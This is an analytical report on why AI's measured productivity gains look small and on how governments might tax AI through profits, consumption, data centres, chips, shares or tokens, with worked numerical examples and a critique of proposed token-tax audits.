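
In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly reflects earlier factors. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from industry data. A small group of industries accounts for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the aggregate change.

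### Why the gains look small

One explanation is that adoption takes time. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels note that economists took about 13 years to agree that information technology had made a large contribution. By then they had better price indexes and had started counting software as investment, and firms were using many more computers.

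The extent of AI adoption is uncertain. TechInformed, reporting on another BEA paper, puts the share of American businesses using AI at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, and neither percentage measures how much work AI does.

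Another explanation is that firms are making investments that the accounts don't record. Suppose a company with 100 workers sells $10 million of services a year. It then assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around agents, so sales fall to $9 million. The next year, all 100 are back at their usual work and sales reach $10.5 million.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
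| Growth in sales per worker | | −10% | +17% |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign at $1 million | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Growth, counting the redesign | | 0% | +5% |

Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Measured growth is too low while firms are building up the new organisation and too high once they start to benefit from it. The J-curve can therefore explain a delay in measured gains, but it also means that the statistics will overstate any later boom.

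Unrecorded investment in redesign and retraining would have to rise by about 1 percent of GDP, or $300 billion, in a single year to hide one percentage point of American growth. This is more than the $219 billion that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for all American AI compute in 2025. Hidden growth of a few tenths of a point seems more plausible.

Alternatively, the gains may be small. A firm may use agents for minor tasks, spend the saved time checking their work, or buy them because competitors have. The evidence from the United States fits this explanation about as well as it fits slow adoption.

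### Could the statistics be missing the gains?

Economists also debated mismeasurement when productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s while smartphones and free online services spread. Chad Syverson in 2017, and David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016, examined whether the statistics had missed the benefits of these technologies. According to Korinek and McKelvey's summary, both papers concluded that the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it didn't match the pattern across countries. Measurement errors would also have had to get worse over time to make growth appear to slow.

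Korinek and McKelvey accept this conclusion and don't claim that AI distorts headline figures much today. But they think AI may turn out to be different from earlier technologies. Those technologies made people more productive, so human time and attention limited the gains. If AI can replace labour, that limit weakens.

This is a good reason to expect larger gains, but a weaker reason to expect statisticians to miss them. When the tax firm replaced its clerks, its recorded hours fell while its recorded output didn't, so the gain was easy to see even without a good deflator for agents. Statisticians are more likely to miss gains when households replace a paid professional with a cheap agent, or when agents improve the quality of a service. Most of the benefit people get from free chatbots is consumer surplus, which GDP isn't meant to measure.

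Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound on AI's contribution to American GDP growth of 2 percentage points for 2024 and 4 points for 2025, assuming that all the measured improvement reaches final output. For comparison, BLS puts growth in business output in 2025 at 2.5 percent.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure for 2025. AI production was worth about 0.3 percent of GDP in 2024, and by their estimates its volume rose 24-fold the next year. That adds about 7 points to growth at 2024 prices, but 0.7 points at 2025 prices, when AI was far cheaper. A Fisher index averages the two and gives a little under 4 points. The bound depends heavily on the index formula as well as the deflator. The true effect is probably far below the bound, because many AI services are intermediate inputs whose deflator errors cancel.

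### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes time | Heavy users gain now, and the total rises as AI spending spreads | AI spending by firm, linked to output and hours |
| Firms are making unrecorded investments | Productivity dips after a firm adopts agents, then recovers | Hours spent on redesign and retraining |
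| The statistics miss the gains | Counts of finished work, adjusted for quality, grow faster than official volumes | Better price indexes, and AI sales by type of buyer |
| The gains are small | Heavy users do no better than similar firms, even after several years | All of the above, over a long period |

Highfill and Samuels consider it crucial to have data on AI spending by industry and constant-quality price indexes. With both, BEA could treat AI as a separate input in the growth-accounting equation instead of relying on comparisons between groups of industries. In their earlier paper, they also asked for more industry detail, consistent survey questions from year to year, and a clear way to separate firms that make AI from firms that use it.

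Spending data alone would still not show whether agents caused a firm's gains. Well-run firms that are already growing may be the first to buy agents, and they would look like beneficiaries even if the agents did nothing. Statistical agencies should record when each firm started using agents and link that date to the firm's output and hours over the several years before it. A large provider could offer an even better test by giving customers access in a random order, since the firms still waiting would show what happens without the agents.

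## Choosing what to tax when AI replaces paid work

When the tax-preparation firm replaced eight clerks with agents, its contribution to GDP stayed the same, but income moved from wages to surplus. A government that taxes wages more heavily than profits loses revenue from this change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the government takes 35 percent of labour costs, through income and payroll taxes combined, and 25 percent of surplus. In the last column, competitors have also bought agents, which forces the firm to cut its fee by a fifth, and the number of returns stays the same.

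| | Ten clerks | Two clerks and agents | The same, with lower fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Labour cost | $400,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Surplus | $300,000 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| Tax on labour | $140,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Tax on surplus | $75,000 | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| Total receipts | $215,000 | $168,000 | $118,000 |

The table omits tax from the provider and from clerks who find other work. If the whole $60,000 fee becomes taxable surplus in the same country, it yields $15,000 in tax. A clerk who finds another job at $40,000 yields $14,000. Tax receipts would then recover fully if three of the eight clerks found such jobs, or six after the price cut. Customers will also spend the $200,000 they save, but some of that may pay the clerks' new wages, so we shouldn't count both.

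The provider's $15,000 is optimistic for now. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

### How much revenue depends on wages

Labour's share of American business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, on the BLS figures in the previous section. Its share of federal revenue is even larger. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts payroll taxes at about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes at 49 percent. About a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income, so labour provides 36 + (0.8 × 49), or about 75 percent of revenue, including tax on retirement income.

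Tax revenue can grow even as the labour share falls, because the economy also grows. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* calculates that the labour share would have to drop 5 percentage points in one year, from about 57 percent, before revenue declined. At the rates in the table and with 2 percent growth, the threshold is about 6 points. But it depends on the gap between the two tax rates. At 30 percent on labour and 5 percent on capital, a drop of 1.5 points would be enough.

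*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article by Gordon and Patel, reports scenarios by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. In every scenario, AI lowers projected US federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percent of GDP relative to the baseline. Debt still rises, from 101 percent of GDP today to about 126 percent in the best case. The reduction is largest when workers lose jobs and the gains go to people at the top, so lost wages needn't make the budget worse.

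In Europe, the result depends on what happens to public services. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model the deficit before interest payments, with every item as a share of value added:

Deficit = public services − labour taxes − capital taxes − consumption taxes − other net revenue

In the main scenario for the EU, automation raises output by 12 percent, but the deficit grows by nearly 1 percent of value added. Tax receipts rise more slowly than the economy, while people want more health care and education as they get richer. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of value added. Under the existing tax system, services could grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. If foreigners own the additional capital, the deficit can grow even with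 services fixed, because some of the income escapes domestic taxes.

### What each tax base reaches

Ramzanali sorts the 34 options into six groups: data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, automation, and general tax reforms. The list shows who would pay each tax, but the payer can often pass the cost on, so the table compares eight tax bases by who probably bears the tax in the end.

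| Base | What it measures | Who probably bears it | Ways to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Revenue minus deductible costs | Mainly shareholders, partly workers and customers | Shift profits abroad, increase deductions |
| Consumption | Household spending | Consumers, including those who live off wealth | Hide sales, buy from unregistered foreign sellers |
| Capital gains | Rising value of shares and other assets | Owners of the assets | Keep the assets instead of selling |
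| Company equity | Ownership of the company | Existing shareholders and later founders | Stay under the size threshold, move abroad |
| Data centres and electricity | Operators' receipts or power use | Operators and their customers | Build abroad, generate power on site |
| Chips | Purchases or imports of hardware | Operators and their customers | Rent compute abroad, keep old chips |
| AI revenue | Sales of AI services | Deployers and consumers | Bundle AI with other products |
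| AI use | Tokens, or payments for them | Deployers and consumers | Run open models, change how tokens are counted |

The bottom four bases are small relative to the lost revenue. Recovering the lost $47,000 from the tax firm's $60,000 fee alone would take a 78 percent tax. Most of the gain went to the firm, whose surplus rose by $260,000, and a tax on profits applies directly to that gain. Raising the rate on the firm's surplus from 25 to about 33 percent would restore the original receipts. After the price cut, the rate would have to be 52 percent, because much of the gain has passed to customers.

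Consumption taxes can still raise the same revenue when AI agents replace paid work. A 10 percent VAT raises $100,000 from the tax preparation firm's customers before and after the firm starts using agents. If the fee falls, VAT on tax preparation drops to $80,000, but customers pay the other $20,000 when they spend the difference elsewhere.

Taxing capital gains matters most while AI companies are losing money, because their shares can rise for years before the companies owe any profit tax. American law taxes the gain only when the owner sells, and never taxes it if the owner holds the shares until death. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes proposals to tax gains on traded shares every year. For assets that are harder to value, the owner would pay at sale, with an extra charge for the delay. Gordon and Patel note that in the scenario with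 the largest shift to capital, taxing the gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below its current share of GDP.

Companies can also avoid much of the profit tax. Ramzanali cites effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent. Model owners can also move much of their profit to other jurisdictions. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats robots and servers as taxable where they are located, but assumes that the profit from owning the model can move regardless of where the servers are.

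### Data centres, electricity and chips

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), released by Senator Ron Wyden, would place a new tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, at a "low single-digit rate". It would also end three federal tax benefits for new data centres: investment through Opportunity Zone funds, which are meant to help poor areas; 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it; and favourable treatment of rents paid to property trusts.

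Receipts are harder to hide than profits, but a tax on receipts allows no deduction for costs. At a 2 percent rate, an operator with $100 million of receipts owes $2 million whether its profit is $5 million or $30 million. The tax takes 40 percent of the profit in the first case and about 7 percent in the second.

A company that uses its own data centre may have no receipts to tax. The staff paper therefore proposes a minimum taxable amount for the largest operators and customers, made up of their running costs, part of the cost of their assets and a profit mark-up. If those costs came to $85 million a year and the mark-up was 20 percent, the company would pay tax on at least $102 million. The paper also proposes reducing the tax for most older facilities. If $1 million of a centre's $5 million in assets dated from 2023, the operator would pay 20 percent less.

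Such a tax would raise useful money for local projects but hardly affect the federal budget. Korinek and McKelvey estimate American AI compute in 2025 at $219 billion, and two percent of that is $4.4 billion, or about 0.015 percent of GDP. Data centres also do work besides AI, so the actual tax base would be larger.

An electricity tax is simpler. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres above 1 megawatt and expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. But power use doesn't track the value of AI output. In the earlier example, a gigawatt-hour supplied $1.6 million of compute on old chips and $2.5 million on new ones, but the tax would be $10,000 in both cases. This mismatch doesn't matter if the tax is meant to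 pay for strain on the grid. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that lawmakers would need a rule for on-site power, which utilities don't meter.

A chip tax has the opposite timing, raising most of its money while operators are building and little once they have finished. It also leaves the AI model untaxed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that tax analysis should separate AI software from the hardware it runs on.

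### Paying the tax in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make large AI companies pay the Treasury in newly issued shares, giving it half of each company. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing an investor's 10 percent stake to 5 percent.

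The shares would go into a fund under an independent commission, which would vote the shares and appoint directors. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, paying out 5 percent of the fund a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. Under the bill, no distribution can require the fund to sell its shares, so without voluntary sales the money would have to come from dividends, and companies that lose money rarely pay any. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the American AI sector's entire output in 2025 at $251 billion, although that excludes the chip makers that the bill covers. Sanders's office says the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if their values fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but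 the yearly payments would shrink with the fund.

Once a company owes the tax, it must give the Treasury one new share for every share it sells to investors. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and the Treasury owns half. If it raises $1 billion from new investors, it is worth $11 billion and the Treasury's half rises to $5.5 billion. The new investors hold $1 billion, so the original private owners have $4.5 billion left, down from $5 billion. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares.

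Sanders's proposal would require companies with other lines of business to separate them from AI within 90 days, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Leddy also quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that a government can't regulate companies neutrally while owning part of them. This objection also applies to President Trump's proposal for a direct federal stake in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had not said how large that stake would be.

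Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see public ownership as insurance, because its returns stay modest if AI disappoints and grow if AI transforms the economy. A government that buys shares at the market price gets this insurance without discouraging investment. Taking half of the existing shares without paying for them wouldn't undo past investments, but founders of the next AI company would expect to lose half of their shares too.

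### The case against taxing inputs

In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should normally avoid taxes that change how firms produce, provided it can set its other taxes well. Suppose an agent can check a tax return for $6 and older software can do it for $8. A $3 tax on each agent check makes the software cheaper for the firm, so the firm switches. The government then collects nothing from the tax, and each check uses $2 more in resources.

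Korinek and Lockwood therefore support taxes on AI services when households buy them, but oppose taxes on the robots and compute that firms use in production, at least while people still consume most output. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) A token tax would exempt business customers, as VAT in effect does. This exemption is efficient, but it also covers the tax firm's agents, which most advocates of an AI tax want to tax.

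Profits must similarly be divided into the normal return that investors require and anything above it, which economists call rent. Suppose a provider invests $100 million and needs $110 million back but gets $150 million, so the rent is $40 million. With a 50 percent tax and an immediate deduction for the full investment, the government bears $50 million of the investment and later takes $75 million. The investors put in $50 million, need $55 million back and get $75 million, so they keep half the rent and would still have invested.

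This works only if the company can't also deduct interest and the government shares losses as fully as gains. Korinek and Lockwood warn that high profits can also be a reward for risk, and that true rent is hard to identify in practice.

### Labour and machines in the US tax code

The Diamond-Mirrlees result assumes that other taxes are set optimally, but Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that US taxes are not. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labour is 25.5 to 33.5 percent, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

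For example, a task might cost an employer $100, including $30 in tax, and the worker wouldn't do it for less than the remaining $70. If an agent can do it for $95, the employer saves $5 by switching, but the government loses $30, and the economy spends $95 on work a person would have done for $70. If the agent costs $40, the switch is worthwhile overall because the employer's $60 saving exceeds the lost tax.

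Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital, which would raise employment by 4 percent. If those rates are politically impossible, they find that an automation tax of about 10 percent would raise employment by 1.14 percent. That tax would stop the switch to the $95 agent but not to the $40 one. It wouldn't have saved the eight clerks' jobs, because the agents cut the cost of their work by 81 percent.

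Wamhoff and colleagues find a similar bias in how the tax code treats a $500,000 machine, which a firm can deduct at once, and a worker who earns $500,000 over ten years. The comparison is strongest when the firm borrows to buy the machine, because it then gets the deduction years before it has paid. The comparison doesn't apply to agents billed by the month, because the tax firm deducts its $60,000 fee in the year it pays, just as it deducted the clerks' wages. The provider benefits from early deductions when it buys chips.

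### Limited and temporary automation taxes

Other models justify an automation tax only under certain conditions. A robot tax can be worthwhile while older workers are stuck in routine occupations, but the best rate falls to zero once they retire. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. But *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) fits a model to the US economy and finds that the best robot tax is zero in the main case.

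*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work by Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that when a firm lays people off, it ignores the demand that other firms lose. A profit tax wouldn't correct this, because *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a tax taking the same share of profit whether or not a firm automates doesn't change its decision. The tax firm's surplus after a 25 percent tax rises from $225,000 to $420,000 when it automates, and after a 50 percent tax it still rises from $150,000 to $280,000. To stop the switch, the government would need a charge on automation itself of more than $260,000.

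Governments that want to discourage automation therefore need a different tax from those that only want revenue. They also have to define what they are taxing. Wamhoff and colleagues give the examples of a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer junior lawyers without dismissing anyone, and a new company that never had employees to replace. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). South Korea avoided the question with its so-called robot tax, which changed an existing tax credit for investment in automation.

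### If wages become a small part of income

Korinek and Lockwood's working paper looks further ahead. In their model, the most a government can raise from labour is:

Maximum labour-tax revenue ÷ output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people cut their work when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxing wages is 44 percent of output with a labour share of 57 percent, and 26 percent with a labour share of 30 percent. Revenue of 26 percent would just cover current American tax revenue of about 25 percent of GDP, but only at a tax rate of 87 percent on wages. With a labour share of 10 percent, the maximum falls below 10 percent of output.

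They recommend moving towards consumption taxes, which also reach people who live off shares. Raising all current American revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5 percent (0.25 ÷ ⅔), because revenue is about a quarter of income and consumption is about two thirds. A permanent tax at that rate has the same effect as a 27 percent tax on wages and existing wealth (0.375 ÷ 1.375). The consumption tax would fall heavily on poorer households unless the government returned some of the money to them or taxed high spenders at higher rates.

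Even consumption taxes fail if AI companies reinvest nearly everything and people consume little of what AI produces. Korinek and Lockwood model this case as an AI system that owns all capital. The best yearly tax on that capital is about 4 percent in the simplest version of the model and 11 percent under other plausible assumptions. Nothing in today's accounts resembles this economy, so the result is a poor guide to setting tax rates today.

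### A specific AI tax or neutral reform

Gordon and Patel think that taxing capital income better would do more for workers and the budget than a tax on AI. They mainly argue that an AI tax can't both slow AI adoption and raise a lot of money, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax. ITIF adds that a compute tax would slow productivity growth and send data centres to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

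Supporters of specific taxes often have other aims. Ramzanali wants data centres to bear the costs they impose on communities, and sees taxes as a way to discourage layoffs and limit corporate power. A broad profit tax serves none of these aims well. Standard tax theory is closer to Ramzanali's view on local costs, since it also supports taxing harm to others. A neutral tax on such harm would charge every large electricity user, including aluminium smelters, for the strain it puts on the grid.

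Supporters of neutral taxation also disagree about what neutrality requires. Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres. According to the Tax Foundation, it would apply to facilities where AI accounts for at least 20 percent of use, except buildings with a high environmental rating. Tax Foundation analysts oppose singling out data centres and would rather tax the resulting profits. Wamhoff and colleagues describe slower deductions for all equipment, which would be equally neutral between industries but would tax investment more. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute would start by removing the AI industry's subsidies, including state and local ones, because he expects companies to build the data centres anyway.

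Neutral reform is the stronger option for replacing lost revenue, because most of the gain from agents can go to deployers and their customers. A specific tax makes more sense for addressing a particular harm or deliberately slowing job losses. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, warn that any fixed policy is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or help them. Representative Greg Casar's proposed token tax would address this uncertainty by linking its rate to unemployment.

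Finance ministries can watch for signs that the tax base has moved. If wages fall as a share of income and profits rise but profit-tax receipts don't, companies are probably shifting profits or claiming larger deductions. If the wage share falls but profits don't rise, and the prices of AI-heavy services fall, the gains have gone to customers, and a higher profit tax will recover little of the lost revenue.

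## Designing and collecting a compute or token tax

As of early December 2026, no country seems to have a tax in force on AI tokens or compute. VAT already applies to many AI sales, and Ramzanali lists cloud-computing taxes that could cover more of them, but neither is specific to AI.

The most detailed proposal is the bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026. The House referred it to two committees, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, companies that develop, sell access to or modify large AI models would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their sales of AI services each year, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise with unemployment.

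Three business figures have suggested simpler taxes. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent of revenue from model use. Digital Today reports that the investor Mark Cuban wants a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Gabriel Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, suggests a 10 percent surcharge on token charges and says that DuckDuckGo, the search company he founded, would be willing to pay it.

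| | What it taxes | Rate | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | Value of tokens or sales of AI services | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | Some research and nonprofit uses |
| Cuban | Number of tokens | Under 50 cents per million | Open-source models, AI run on personal devices |
| Weinberg | Token charges | 10% | None specified |
| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3% | None specified |

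People call all four "token taxes", but only Cuban's is a fixed amount per token. The others are percentages of a price or value.

### What to meter

A government could tax chip-hours, the number of operations the chips perform, tokens, or the price customers pay.

Chip-hours are easy to count in a large data centre, but a flat tax on them raises the price of cheaper chips by a larger percentage. In the earlier example, an old chip rented for $2 an hour and a new one for $5. A tax of 20 cents per chip-hour adds 10 percent to the first price and 4 percent to the second. Suppose a job takes 10 hours on old chips, at a cost of $20, or 4.1 hours on new ones, at $20.50. With the tax, the old chips cost $22 and the new ones $21.32, so the operator switches to the new chips even though they use more resources.

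Counting operations avoids this problem but makes the tax depend on how efficiently a model runs. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model that writes the code for a website. If its developer halves the number of operations needed, the tax halves too, although the customer gets the same code. They conclude that tokens track the economic value of AI work more steadily than operations do. But the number of tokens also changes even when the product stays the same. Token use by the tax-return agents in the section on price indexes rose from 0.5 million per attempt to 3 million in a year.

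A tax on all compute would also apply to training, so a company would owe it before it had sold anything. Taxes on tokens sold or on revenue avoid that.

The main weakness of a fixed charge per token is that token prices vary widely. The table compares 50 cents per million tokens, the upper limit of Cuban's proposal, with a 3 percent tax.

| Price per million tokens | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price | 3% tax |
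|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | $0.50 | 2% | $0.75 |
| $4.00 | $0.50 | 12.5% | $0.12 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 33% | $0.045 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 100% | $0.015 |

The $1.50 row also applies to the $25 model if its price falls 94 percent in a year, the rate Korinek and McKelvey estimated for the cheapest model of a given ability. Zhu found, however, that the average list price rose about 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The average burden of a fixed charge would therefore have fallen slightly, but it would have grown for customers who kept moving to the cheapest model that could do their work.

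David Friedman, as summarised by The AI Daily Brief, argues that falling prices leave a government with two bad choices. It can keep the charge fixed, so that it eventually exceeds the price, or cut the charge as prices fall and lose revenue. The second part of this argument is weak because revenue also depends on how much people buy. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on inference grew 142 percent in 2025 despite falling prices. Receipts from a percentage tax would have grown at the same rate.

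Token counts also differ between models. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might turn a contract into 10,000 tokens at one provider and 13,000 at another. With a fixed charge per token, the tax for reading the same contract would be 30 percent higher at the second provider. Token counts can also vary by language. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates for model families and languages. They worry less about tokenisers, since a tax would encourage providers to make them more efficient. But a provider could also fit more text into each token just to lower its tax.

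Casar's bill, according to Leddy, defines tokens as discrete units of data, which leaves providers free to choose the unit's size. Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that the bill taxes the higher of two measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining the token.

Discounts also complicate fixed per-token charges. Suppose an agent reads 3 million tokens at $4 per million, but the system has already processed 2.4 million of them, and the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for those. The customer pays $3.36. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens adds $1.50, or 45 percent, if the repeated tokens count, and 30 cents, or 9 percent, if they don't. A 10 percent tax on the payment adds 34 cents and needs no rule about repeated tokens.

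### Who pays, and who is exempt

Collecting the tax from providers makes sense because there are few of them and, as Casar points out, they already track usage to bill their largest customers. Providers would probably pass much of the cost on to deployers and households.

Weinberg chose 10 percent to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. If the tax-preparation firm owed 10 percent on both clerks and agents, the tax wouldn't change their relative cost. But the tax on agents wouldn't replace the revenue from the clerks, since 10 percent of the eight clerks' $320,000 is $32,000 and 10 percent of the $60,000 fee is $6,000.

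Tokens can be taxed twice when a company resells them as part of another service. Suppose a provider sells $100 of tokens to an accounting-software company, which uses them in a $300 bookkeeping service. A 3 percent tax on each sale raises $12, but it would raise only $9 if the software company ran its own model. Unless the law gives credit for tax already paid, companies have a reason to merge or build their own models.

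Korinek and Lockwood point out in a Brookings article that preventing this is another reason to exempt business customers. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption, although it fits badly with their case for the tax. They present token taxes as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove the incentive to choose AI over human workers, but the exempt businesses make most of those choices. A government that wants to influence these choices could exempt purchases for resale but tax companies that use the tokens themselves.

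Irwin and colleagues would also exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. The threshold should work as an allowance, with only the revenue above it taxed. If a 3 percent tax applied to all the revenue of any company above $200 million, a company with $199 million would owe nothing and one with $201 million would owe about $6 million. With an allowance, the larger company would owe $30,000. The law would also have to combine the revenue of related companies, or a large provider could split itself into small ones to stay below the threshold.

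Open models need their own rule, since a firm can run one without buying tokens. Cuban would leave them untaxed. Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, the company that deploys an open model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That would cover the tax firm if it replaced its eight clerks with an open model. It's less clear what a new competitor would owe if it ran the same model but had never employed a clerk.

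### A rate that follows unemployment

The starting tax rates in Casar's bill apply while U-4, an American measure of unemployment, is at or below 5 percent. If U-4 is higher, formulas in the bill raise both tax rates. U-4 includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. Fortune (2026) reported that the latest ordinary unemployment rate, as of early June 2026, was 4.3 percent.

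The trigger is meant to raise more money when more people need help. The proposals from Anthropic that Fortune described also tie the government's response to unemployment, with stages at 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A banking crisis would raise the tax on AI companies, although the bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in extraordinary national emergencies. The trigger could also miss real damage, because U-4 may hardly rise if agents push clerks into worse-paid jobs or early retirement.

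The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs.

The gap between the two starting rates has a less obvious effect. Suppose a provider sells $100 million of AI services and processes no other tokens. Its sales give a tax of $3 million, more than the $2 million due on token value. If it also processes $40 million of tokens for free users and its own staff, the token measure rises to $2.8 million, and it still pays $3 million. Only when unsold use exceeds half the value of sales does the token measure take over:

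0.02 × token value > 0.03 × sales, so token value > 1.5 × sales

A provider could therefore give away or use a lot of AI without paying more tax. Setting both rates at 3 percent would remove this allowance.

### AI use without a separate price

A percentage tax works best when AI has its own price. Suppose the price of the office suite from earlier rises from $20 to $25 a month when the seller adds an AI assistant. A 3 percent tax comes to 75 cents on the whole price, 15 cents on the increase, and nothing if the seller says the assistant is free. A government would need a rule for splitting the price, such as subtracting what the seller charges for the suite without AI.

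A fixed charge per token has the opposite problem with subscriptions. One customer on a $20 plan might use 1 million tokens a month and another 100 million. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax is 50 cents for the first customer and $50 for the second. The provider would have to raise the price for everyone, limit use, or stop selling flat-rate plans.

Providers charge nothing for free use or for the agents their own engineers use to write code. Amodei's proposal would exempt both, because it applies only when the AI company makes money. Casar's token measure could in principle cover both, but someone would have to determine their market value. For a public model, the list price minus typical discounts is a reasonable starting point. For an internal model the provider has never sold, the tax office would have to estimate a price from a similar model or from costs.

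### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the tax bills of the AI providers that rent their chips. The procedure has three stages, and an auditor moves to the next only if the current one fails.

1. **Black-box audit.** The cloud company keeps its own record of tokens, which the tax office compares with the provider's report. The auditor sees what goes into the model and what comes out, but not how the model produced it.
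2. **Norm-based tax.** If the auditor can't verify the count, the tax office uses the average number of tokens per run for that type of model. If the provider reports 200 million tokens for 1 million runs and the norm is 500 per run, it pays tax on 500 million.
3. **White-box audit.** The provider has to let an outside auditor inspect how the model generates its output.

The first stage is difficult. Cloud companies already record how much compute a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, but the law would have to require them to record tokens too. Providers can also split the same text into tokens in more than one way, or swap an expensive model for a cheap one. Many models generate long reasoning that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues suggest watermarks and secure hardware that could confirm the count, but both need more research.

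The norm creates its own loophole. A provider that used 900 tokens per run could report 500, match the norm and save 44 percent of its tax. The norm limits underreporting by ordinary users of a model, but heavy users, such as agents, can still save tax by underreporting down to the norm.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are still unsolved and that an audit today would need the third. Yet they rate the auditability of a token tax as high in their comparison of taxes. That rating seems premature for a tax that depends on token counts.

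The table tests each type of tax, and the audit, on the difficult cases.

| Case | Fixed charge per token | Percentage of sales | What the audit can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tokenisers | Different tax on the same text | Same tax if prices match | Check counts but not make them comparable |
| Repeated text | Ignores discounts | Follows discounts | Count it, if logs separate it |
| Hidden reasoning | Provider can underreport it | Covered if the bill includes it | Count it reliably only at the third stage |
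| AI bundled with software | Applies if the seller logs tokens | Needs a rule for splitting the price | Count tokens but not split the price |
| Free use | Applies | Raises nothing | Count tokens but not value them |
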